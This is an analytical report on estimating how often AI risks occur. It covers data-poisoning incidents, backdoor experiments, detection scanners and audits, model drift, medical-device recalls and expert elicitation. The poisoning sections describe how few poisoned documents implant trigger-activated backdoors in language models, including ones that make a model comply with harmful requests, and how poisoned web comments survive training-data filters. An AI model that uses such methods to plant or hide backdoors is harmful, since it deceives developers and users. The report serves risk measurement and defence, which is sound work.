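1. Someone publishes or supplies tampered material, such as a web page, a training label or a shared model.
2. A developer ingests it, meaning that it becomes part of what a model is built from.
3. The model's behaviour changes.
4. The change harms somebody.

News stories call any of these "poisoning", although most tampered material probably never gets past publication. Many also use the word for ordinary malware that reaches people who work with AI.

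### Sorting the public record

Microsoft's chatbot Tay went through all four steps in less than a day in 2016, though not all of its abusive posts came from data poisoning. Users also got Tay to post abuse by telling it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. The spammers who sent Gmail false reports are known to have reached only the first step.

Some cases never reach the press. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only two described poisoning. One of them reported that a partner company's data labellers felt threatened by automation and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models. The other wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. Another respondent described a case that looked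 like poisoning, in which a model got worse because a badly configured filter had left too much of one family of malware in its training data.

Malicious files on model-sharing sites are usually malware. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face whose files could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. The attackers were targeting the computer and used the model only to deliver the code. A shared model can also be poisoned in the strict sense, as PoisonGPT was, but that was a demonstration with no victim.

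The same distinction applies to machine-learning packages. In December 2022 attackers used a fake component of the PyTorch library to steal data from developers' machines, and in December 2024 others hid a cryptocurrency miner in the image-recognition package Ultralytics. Neither attack was meant to alter a model. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm called Miasma that infected 32 software packages in June 2026 and used AI coding tools to run its code. Miasma is also malware rather than data poisoning, despite the paper's title and its use of the word "poisoned".

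Websites written to influence chatbots are harder to classify. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda about a third of the time. Several cited the network's articles, which suggests they found them through web search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports a similar case, in which false posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat false results without any change to the model, so such cases are not data poisoning unless someone shows that the model learned the claim in training. They aren't prompt injection either, because the posts contain false statements and no instructions.

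The best evidence of ingestion comes from opponents of AI companies' data collection. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that feed generated pages to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes, a "tarpit", traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages, mainly to waste their time.

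Between January and June 2026, the web archive Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that run such tools, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The developers of another tarpit, Iocaine, had 4,353 more on their own sites. The researchers excluded these because nobody had disclosed the sites on Reddit. Including them would raise the total to 4,917.

A page in an archive may not end up in a training dataset. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, and found one Nepenthes page from early 2025. They did not check whether it had changed any model's behaviour, and one page of nonsense is unlikely to have had any effect.

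| Year | Case | Is it data poisoning? | Furthest step confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tay | Yes, at least in part | Harm |
| 2017–18 | False reports to Gmail's spam filter | Yes, attempted | Tampered data supplied |
| 2022 or earlier | Sabotage by data labellers | Yes | Changed behaviour, according to one respondent |
| 2022 or earlier | Systems retrained to give false outputs | Probably | Changed behaviour, according to one respondent |
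| 2022 | Fake PyTorch component | No, malware | None |
| 2024 | Malicious files on Hugging Face | No, malware | None |
| 2024 | Ultralytics package | No, malware | None |
| 2025 | Pravda websites | Not shown | Publication |
| 2025 | Nepenthes page in FineWeb | Borderline, since tarpits mainly waste crawlers' time | Ingestion into a dataset |
| 2026 | Poison Fountain | Yes, attempted | Publication, with 14 documents in a web archive |
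| 2026 | DuckDuckGo's search summary | Not shown | Publication |
| 2026 | Miasma worm | No, malware | None |

Tay is the only case here with publicly documented harm from poisoning. These cases don't come from a systematic search, so dividing one case by the number of years since 2016 would not give a meaningful rate.

### Why recent years always look safe

Because a backdoor can stay hidden for years, the way an analyst dates the cases can create a false trend. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attackers plant ten backdoors every year from 2021 to 2026, and that each undiscovered backdoor has a 15% chance of being found in any year, including the year it is planted.

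| Year | Planted that year | Of those, found by the end of 2026 | Found during that year, whenever planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 10 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 2026 | 10 | 1.5 | 6.2 |

Attackers planted the 60 backdoors at a constant rate, and about 35 were still hidden at the end of the period. Counting the discovered backdoors by the year they were planted makes poisoning appear to fall by three quarters, while counting them by the year they were found makes it appear to quadruple.

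If the analyst knew the 15% chance, nowcasting would correctly estimate that ten backdoors were planted in 2026 (1.5 / 0.15 = 10). But nobody has measured that chance for real backdoors.

Tampered training data can also take a long time to find. More than a year and a half passed between the crawl that collected the Nepenthes page and the study that reported it. Some tools also make later searches harder. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so investigators can't search for copies of a known document.

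### What the experiments add

Experiments can show how likely an attempt is to succeed. The best known is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, into the training data, and trained every configuration three times.

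With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be about 600 times as much.

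Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, so the study can't be used to estimate how often published material ends up there.

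Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that missing step for comments on web pages. They simulated the process and posted nothing on real sites. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When they inserted a poisoned comment, it survived the conversion of the page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to select training data:

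0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13% of pages

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times. A security team could record the same campaign as 190,000 attempts, 6,300 attempts or one attempt.

It isn't clear that 250 such pages would be enough. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the earlier study, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions. Later fine-tuning also weakened the effect on opinions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about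 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Filters remove some poisoned material for its format rather than its errors. Zhang and colleagues found errors in about two thirds of the Poison Fountain code they checked, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a standard set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of its text that passed ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the filters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) goes further, arguing that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

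Poisoning a finished model is even cheaper. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned a freely downloadable model in an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can cause coding agents to run malicious code.

To turn any of this into a yearly rate, an analyst would need the number of attempts:

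harmful poisonings per year = attempts × chance of ingestion × chance that behaviour changes × chance of harm

The experiments help estimate the two middle chances. Suppose, for illustration, that multiplying them by the chance of harm gives 10%. One serious campaign a year would then lead to an average of 0.1 harmful poisonings, and 100 campaigns would lead to 10. The finding that 250 documents can be enough might justify raising the 10%, but it doesn't help determine whether there is 1 campaign a year or 100. An attack that takes little effort may attract more attackers, but nobody has measured by how much.

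The closest thing to a count of data poisoning attempts is a count of online posts about them. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 actions against AI in Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026, and 151 of them involved data poisoning. Many posts only discussed a tool, and criminals who want to plant a backdoor have no reason to announce it on Reddit.

### What an audit that finds nothing can rule out

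An audit can provide an upper limit without any count of attempts. Suppose auditors test 300 AI systems for poisoning and find none, and their test catches 20% of poisoned systems. Both numbers are made up. As with any count of zero, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of discoveries is 3. The expected number of discoveries is 300 × 0.2 × the share of poisoned systems, so

upper limit = 3 / (300 × 0.2) = 0.05, or 5%

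If the auditors had ignored the weakness of their test, they would have reported a limit of 1%. The table shows how much the limit depends on the detection rate.

| Share of poisoned systems the test catches | Upper limit after 300 systems with no discovery |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 88% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100%, so the audit rules out nothing |

The 88% is the measured detection rate of the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output. Because the sample is small, the exact 95% interval runs from 74% to 96%. AI News reports 47 poisoned models in total. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner found a working trigger for most of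 them.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. At 21%, an audit of 300 clean systems would produce about 60 false alarms for people to investigate.

Researchers planted all of these backdoors, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the 88% may not apply to bigger models or to more careful attackers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. In a test on language models, the four best detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly when every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. An audit can't support any upper limit if its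 detector is only guessing. In an earlier round, though, most detectors did almost as well on less reliable backdoors as on reliable ones.

A positive result can also be ambiguous. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop similar weaknesses when they learn misleading patterns from clean data, so finding a trigger does not prove that someone attacked the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a detection method produced phrases that resembled a model's hidden trigger, but none set off the backdoor. Auditors would have to decide in advance whether to count such near matches as discoveries.

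The calculation also assumes 300 independent systems. If all 300 run on the same three models, the auditors have in effect tested only three. With a detection rate of 20%, they would find nothing 51% of the time even if all three models were poisoned (0.8³ = 0.51). This problem is realistic because many deployments depend on a few providers.

### A yearly figure for two kinds of firm

If each of the 300 audited systems came from a separate training run at a similar firm, a firm that does four training runs a year could expect at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 poisoned models a year, or one every five years. With an 88% detection rate, the limit would be about one every 22 years. The rate of losses should be lower because not every poisoned model causes harm.

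The survey by Grosse and colleagues comes closest to an observed rate for such firms. Its 139 respondents reported two poisonings, a rate of 1.4% with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 5.1%. The question covered all of their past experience, so if we assume, without data, that this averaged three years, the yearly rate would be about 0.5% per respondent. The true rate may be lower, because respondents volunteered and several people declined because they knew too little about the subject or had not encountered it. It may also be higher, because the survey misses any backdoors that practitioners never found.

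The average will not fit every firm. Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data. That protects a firm from tampered web pages, but not from the labellers in the same survey.

A firm that only uses other companies' models has no training runs of its own, so its exposure depends on which providers it relies on. If it runs 50 systems instead of 5 on the same model, a single poisoning could affect all 50, but the model is no more likely to be poisoned.

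The public record is too short to support a yearly rate for this kind of firm, or even a useful upper limit per provider. If three providers went three years with no known harmful poisoning, the upper limit over those nine provider-years would be 3 / 9 = 0.33 a year for each provider, even if every case came to light. If only 20% did, the limit would be 1.7 a year.

An insurer can still plan for the size of such an event. If each of three providers had a 1% chance of a harmful poisoning each year, again a made-up figure, an insurer with 1,000 customers spread evenly among them would expect 10 affected customers a year on average. In about 97 years out of 100 no customers would be affected, and in nearly all the other years about 333 would be affected at once.

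## Model drift: turning a gradual decline into a yearly rate

Drift is easier to detect than a backdoor, because an organisation can compare a model's predictions with what happened afterwards. The main difficulty in counting drift is deciding when a slow decline becomes an event.

### Three kinds of drift

A model can get worse because its inputs change, because the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, or because a supplier changes the model itself.

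The first kind is covariate shift. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, which uses a model to predict which patients are likely to need hospital care. After a test kit changed in March 2023, the readings for one blood test gradually moved away from those in the training data. Within 18 months, predicted risk would have shifted by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of patients. Clalit noticed the change because it monitored the model's inputs.

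The second kind is concept drift. The invented lender's applicants could have the same incomes and debts as before, but more of them default because interest rates have risen. A model can also come to overestimate risk. The heart disease model in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) increasingly did so, though the error was not large. This fits earlier evidence that heart disease was becoming less common in Britain.

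The third kind affects organisations that use a language model over the internet. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change in the version number. Such a fall can break a customer's software even if only the format of the answers has changed. The paper also cites three bugs at Anthropic in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests for one model.

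An organisation can detect a change in inputs straight away, but it can't confirm concept drift until it knows the outcomes, which may take years for a loan. To detect a change its supplier has made, it has to repeat the same test regularly.

### Is drift a security threat?

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, treats drift as one of three main risks to the security of AI data, alongside poisoning and the supply chain. This grouping is practical because drift and poisoning can both make a model less accurate, and a team that monitors the model's data may discover either. Huwyler also lists drift as a threat, but describes it as "a chronic condition rather than an acute attack".

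The case against treating drift as a security problem is that it usually has no attacker, so there are no attempts to count, and passwords and filters will not prevent it. NSA's own guidance calls the resulting decline "natural and expected". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), places drift under functionality, which concerns whether a system still works as intended, rather than under security. This is the better choice for estimating a yearly rate, because the frequency of drift depends on how fast conditions change and how often somebody updates the model. An insurer couldn't tell from a combined rate for attacks and drift whether a customer needed better defences or more frequent retraining.

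The speed of a decline is a weak basis for labelling its cause. NSA suggests that a slow decline is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack, but one of its own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the inputs overnight. A supplier's update can be just as sudden, and an attacker could poison a model slowly. An analyst should therefore leave the cause as "unknown" until someone has investigated it.

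Fraud detection is a borderline case because criminals deliberately change their methods to avoid detection. If they have not tampered with the model or its training data, the resulting decline is still drift under the definitions used here.

### When a decline becomes an event

A drift event occurs when a chosen measure of performance falls below a stated threshold and stays there for a stated time. It ends when performance recovers or when someone retrains, replaces or retires the model.

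Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model starts at 90% accuracy and loses half a percentage point a month:

months until an event = (starting accuracy − threshold) / monthly loss

A model that starts at 90% accuracy and loses 0.5 percentage points a month reaches a threshold of 87% after (90 − 87) / 0.5 = 6 months and a threshold of 84% after 12 months. If the team retrains the model each time it reaches the threshold and accuracy returns to 90%, the first threshold gives two events a year and the second gives one, although the model declines at the same speed.

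The rate also depends on how often the team retrains the model. If they retrained it every five months, accuracy would never fall below 87.5%, and there would be no events under either threshold. If they never retrained it, there would be one event that never ended. A drift rate from one company is therefore a poor guide for another that retrains on a different schedule.

The required duration reduces false alarms. Suppose the team checks 500 predictions a month, and the model's true accuracy stays at 90%. Measured accuracy would still fall below 87% in about 1.3% of months by chance, so this stable model would have a 14% chance of at least one false event a year. Requiring two such months in a row lowers that chance to about 0.2%, but the team then recognises real events a month later and misses short ones.

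The threshold should be set at the point where the decline starts to matter. For the lender, it could be the default rate at which new loans stop making money. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds in their tests by intuition, and that nobody has settled how to choose them for systems whose answers vary from one run to the next.

If the lender notices in time that the model has crossed a threshold and stops using it, it may lose nothing, so only some drift events count towards its loss event frequency.

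### Models that leave the record early

Many models don't reach the threshold during the observation period because their owners retrain or retire them first. Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, can include these incomplete, or "censored", observations. The table shows five invented models that a team followed for up to a year.

| Model | Months observed | Why observation ended |
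|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | It crossed the threshold |
| B | 6 | The team retrained it on schedule |
| C | 8 | It crossed the threshold |
| D | 9 | The team retired it |
| E | 12 | The year ended |

Two of the five models (40%) crossed the threshold, but this figure underestimates the yearly risk because B and D might have crossed it later in the year. Leaving B and D out would give two out of three, or 67%, but would ignore the months in which they worked well.

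The Kaplan–Meier method solves this by calculating the chance of surviving each crossing among the models still under observation. Five models were under observation when A crossed, so the chance of surviving that point was 4/5. Three were left when C crossed, so the chance was 2/3:

chance of lasting the year = 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53

The estimated chance of a drift event within a year is therefore 47%.

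To get a yearly rate, the analyst divides the two events by the total time observed, which is 39 model-months or 3.25 model-years. This gives 0.62 events per model-year, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 2.2. This simpler calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any age. The assumption fails for the steadily declining model above, which cannot cross in its first five months and is certain to cross in the sixth. With enough cases, an analyst should estimate the risk separately for each age, counted from the last retraining.

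Both methods also assume the models that left early were no closer to failure than the ones that stayed. If the team retrained B because its accuracy had fallen to 87.2%, the estimates would be too low.

### How quickly models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of model ageing. It combined four common types of model with 32 datasets to make 128 pairs, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date. Performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the pairs.

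Some models worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly instead of declining gradually. Others stayed accurate on average, but their individual errors became less predictable. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year while a linear model stayed accurate, so two systems with the same job and the same data can drift at different rates.

The 91% is neither a yearly rate nor the share of models in use that will drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against applying it to AI tools in pathology, and the same caution holds for other fields. Vela and colleagues used data on flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital facilities and the weather in one city. They used each dataset four times, so the 128 pairs are not independent. They also left out data with abrupt changes, such as those a sudden rise in interest rates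 might cause, and did not set a threshold at which a decline would harm anyone.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measures how quickly medical models decline by comparing older models with one trained in the current year. It uses AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Models trained with a new method called ADAPT lost an average of 2.57% of their AUC after two years and 7.65% after eight. With another method, maximin, the losses were 3.47% and 5.16%.

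An analyst can turn these figures into rough event rates by assuming that performance declines in a straight line between the measured points and that someone retrains the model each time performance crosses the threshold.

| Threshold | ADAPT, events a year | Maximin, events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of AUC lost | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 5% of AUC lost | 0.21 | 0.13 |

ADAPT has fewer events than Maximin with the first threshold and more with the second, so the choice of threshold can change which model looks safer. A model with a low rate can also still perform worse overall. Maximin aged slowly over the long term, but its average AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.881 for ADAPT. The ageing figures come from a single group of hospital patients. Both methods are designed to resist drift, so ordinary models may age faster.

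### Changes to hosted language models

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, came closest to observing a yearly rate for changes by suppliers. They monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model) from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or parts of words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts too large to be chance.

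They found 37 likely changes, 36 of them at six providers whose endpoints they had followed for a combined 31.2 years:

36 / 31.2 = 1.2 changes per endpoint per year

The rate was 0.8 at one of the six providers and 2.2 at another. The other four had only one change across their 42 endpoints, which lowers the average for the whole sample.

Some of these changes in output may have been improvements or too small for any customer to notice. If, hypothetically, one change in ten broke a particular customer's application, that customer would have about 0.12 drift events a year from this cause. The changes may also be clustered, since one update to a provider's equipment could affect many endpoints at once. The sample is not random, because the method works only on endpoints that return their probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, 23% of the endpoints the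 researchers could reach did.

Customers can only find out whether a change matters to them by testing their own tasks. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models and found that database and login functions stayed stable across the models, while tasks that required a strict data format often failed. One function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest that the supplier had silently changed something, but the evidence for this is weak, because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

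Companies have used models for credit scoring and fraud detection for decades, but comparable public figures appear to be scarce. The financial data in the study by Vela and colleagues are share prices, which are a poor guide to borrowers or card fraud. An insurer that covers lenders would have to ask them for their records.

### What medical device records show

Medicine has the most developed system for reporting failures. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them.

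Babic and colleagues conclude that neither covariate shift nor concept drift can be reported in MAUDE, because neither counts as an adverse event. MAUDE records individual cases, while drift is visible only across many patients. If a device gives 100 patients an 80% chance each of having a disease and only 30 have it, its estimates are clearly wrong. No single case would show this, because a patient given an 80% chance can still turn out to be healthy.

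The absence of drift from MAUDE is therefore not evidence that drift is rare. MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device, and 32% of the AI reports lack the date of the event. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to update its reporting system to address drift.

Recalls are easier to count. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reported a share of 5.8%, and *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.3%. None of these is a yearly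 rate, because some devices had been on the market for decades and others for months.

Ren and colleagues report a median of 458 days from approval to recall among the 43 recalled devices. It doesn't represent the typical life of an AI device, because it excludes the 860 that had not been recalled when the study ended. Ren and colleagues included those 860 in their main analysis by treating them as censored.

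Lee and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method and estimated that 96.6% of devices had no recall within one year, 93.5% within three years and 91.8% within five. From these figures, an analyst can calculate the yearly risk for devices that have not had a recall so far:

| Time since clearance | Risk of a first recall per year |
|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 0.9% |

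The risk of recall falls as devices age, which suggests that most recalls are due to faults that were there from the start. If drift caused most recalls, the risk would probably rise. However, manufacturers do update some devices, and Lee and colleagues did not count updates that weren't labelled as recalls.

Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could include some drift. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them. Neither study has a separate category for drift, so recall data can't provide even a lower bound for its rate.

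### Why the news misses drift

Databases based on news coverage are even less likely to record drift. A drifting model makes slightly more errors than before, and each looks like an ordinary mistake, so the lender's customers can't tell that the model used to be better. Huwyler attributes the low drift count in the AI Incident Database sample to reporting bias, because companies often don't disclose such internal failures. Even if drift caused a scandal, a database might record only the unfair rejections or lost money.

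Rao and colleagues based their report on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts. One participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". According to the report, many organisations struggle to monitor their systems because they lack a baseline to compare performance with, an agreed threshold for action, or reliable data on the right answers, which can be late, expensive or unavailable. Until organisations agree on thresholds, nobody can simply add their drift counts together. The report focuses on generative AI and doesn't estimate how often drift occurs.

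### What an organisation should log

An organisation's own monitoring logs are the best source for a drift rate, because they can include both the events and how long somebody was looking for them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures, review usage and data drift every week, and examine each algorithm in depth once a year.

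Two of the algorithms suddenly stopped running, one because someone had changed the description attached to the scans and the other because a change to the computer systems had stopped images from reaching it. A third often failed on images from new scanners because the files were too large. When it failed, specialists had to outline the blood vessels by hand, and the median time per case rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

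None of these cases was a gradual loss of accuracy, and the first two algorithms were producing no output. An organisation has to decide in advance whether its drift count includes such failures. Cook and colleagues present the cases as examples, not a complete count, so dividing three by the number of algorithms would not give a reliable rate.

To calculate its own rate, an organisation needs the following records.

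| What to log | Why the calculation needs it |
|---|---|
| Each model's version and the dates it entered and left use | To add up the model-months |
| The reason for each retraining or retirement | To separate routine retraining from a response to falling performance |
| The performance measure, threshold and required duration, and any changes to them | To avoid mistaking a new definition for a new trend |
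| Each prediction, the actual outcome and the date it became known | To measure performance and allow for late outcomes |
| The number of predictions checked and how staff chose them | To estimate chance variation and spot a biased sample |
| The range of each input and the number of runs | To notice changes before outcomes are known |
| For hosted models, the name, date and results of a fixed set of tests | To detect changes by the supplier |
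| The start, end, cause and cost of each event | To count drift events and losses separately |

The actual outcomes are often the hardest to obtain. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. When an AI system reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody routinely checks its answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests giving radiologists a random selection of those X-rays to read, because reports of harm alone would probably miss too many errors.

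As a made-up example, suppose the lender keeps these records for the four models it checks. Over a year, or 48 model-months, it finds three drift events, one of which costs it money.

| | Events | Rate per model-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift events | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 to 2.2 |
| Losses from drift | 1 | 0.25 | 0.006 to 1.4 |

The intervals are wide, but calculating them doesn't require correcting for press coverage or guessing how many models are in use. The lender could apply the same rates to its six unchecked models only if they do similar work and it retrains them as often as the models it checked.

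## Expert judgement, tests of calibration and decisions

An organisation that has no monitoring logs, or faces a threat that rarely shows up in them, can ask experts to estimate a yearly rate, but it is hard to know which experts to believe. Formal methods therefore use ranges instead of single numbers, and some include questions with known answers to test the experts.

### Scoring experts on known answers

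The best-known method that tests experts is Cooke's Classical Model, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes it in detail. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value.

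The analyst compares these shares with the expert's results on the test questions:

T = 2N × sum of [observed share × ln(observed share / expected share)]

N is the number of questions, and the sum runs over the four bands. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. One expert's ranges miss 4 answers, two on each side, which gives a T of 1.8 and a score of 0.62. The other's miss 8, four on each side, which gives a T of 12.4 and a score of 0.006. (In both cases the remaining answers fall evenly around the median.)

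The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are and can drop experts who score below a cut-off. If the two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the better calibrated one would have about 100 times as much weight in the final estimate.

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a typical use of expert judgement, in which the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. For prompt injection, an analyst could first ask experts how many injected messages reviewers found in several companies' unpublished logs, then ask them about companies without logs.

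*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites advice that the Classical Method probably needs more than 10 test questions. It needs even more if the questions are related. In three social-science studies that Calleo examined, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. Questions about AI incidents would often be related. For example, if a database's editors cleared a backlog, that could push several months' counts above the experts' ranges.

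The evidence that performance weights help is also weaker than it first appears. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But the comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and scored the results with the same formula used to calculate the weights.

### How one project built its frequencies

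*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack in which criminals or states use AI as a tool. The models don't cover attacks on AI systems, so their numbers don't apply to prompt injection or poisoning. The models are useful here because the researchers published every step of one estimate.

That estimate concerns ransomware groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through weaknesses in public web applications. The researchers first estimated how many such groups there would be without AI, starting from affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else.

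| Step | Groups left |
|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight large ransomware suppliers (3 × 150 + 5 × 50) | 700 |
| Those with about ten skilled members | 200 |
| Those that attack companies of this size (40%) | 80 |
| Those that both encrypt and steal data (40%) | 32 |
| Those that break in through this kind of weakness (29%) | About 10 |

The 29% comes from a security company's report, but several other inputs are assumptions, including the share of affiliates with ten members. Changing the assumptions gave a range of 1 to 40 groups.

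They then estimated how many attacks each group attempts in a year. A calculation from working hours gave 150. Dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gave 350, and estimating how many attacks would keep a team paid and motivated gave 400. They chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The estimates of 350 and 400 are not independent, because both depend on the assumed 10% success rate.

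Multiplying the central values gives 2,000 attempts a year worldwide. Multiplying the two lowest values gives 75, and multiplying the two highest gives 20,000, a 267-fold range. If the errors in the two inputs are independent, the range is about 60-fold. This is within the 100-fold limit for a usable estimate, but only because the assumed ranges are fairly narrow.

One expert reviewed each of these baseline models. To estimate how much AI would change the numbers, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine followed the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert privately gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They discussed their reasons in a workshop, then revised their estimates privately. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative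 AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the approach in full, asking for all four numbers reduces overconfidence.

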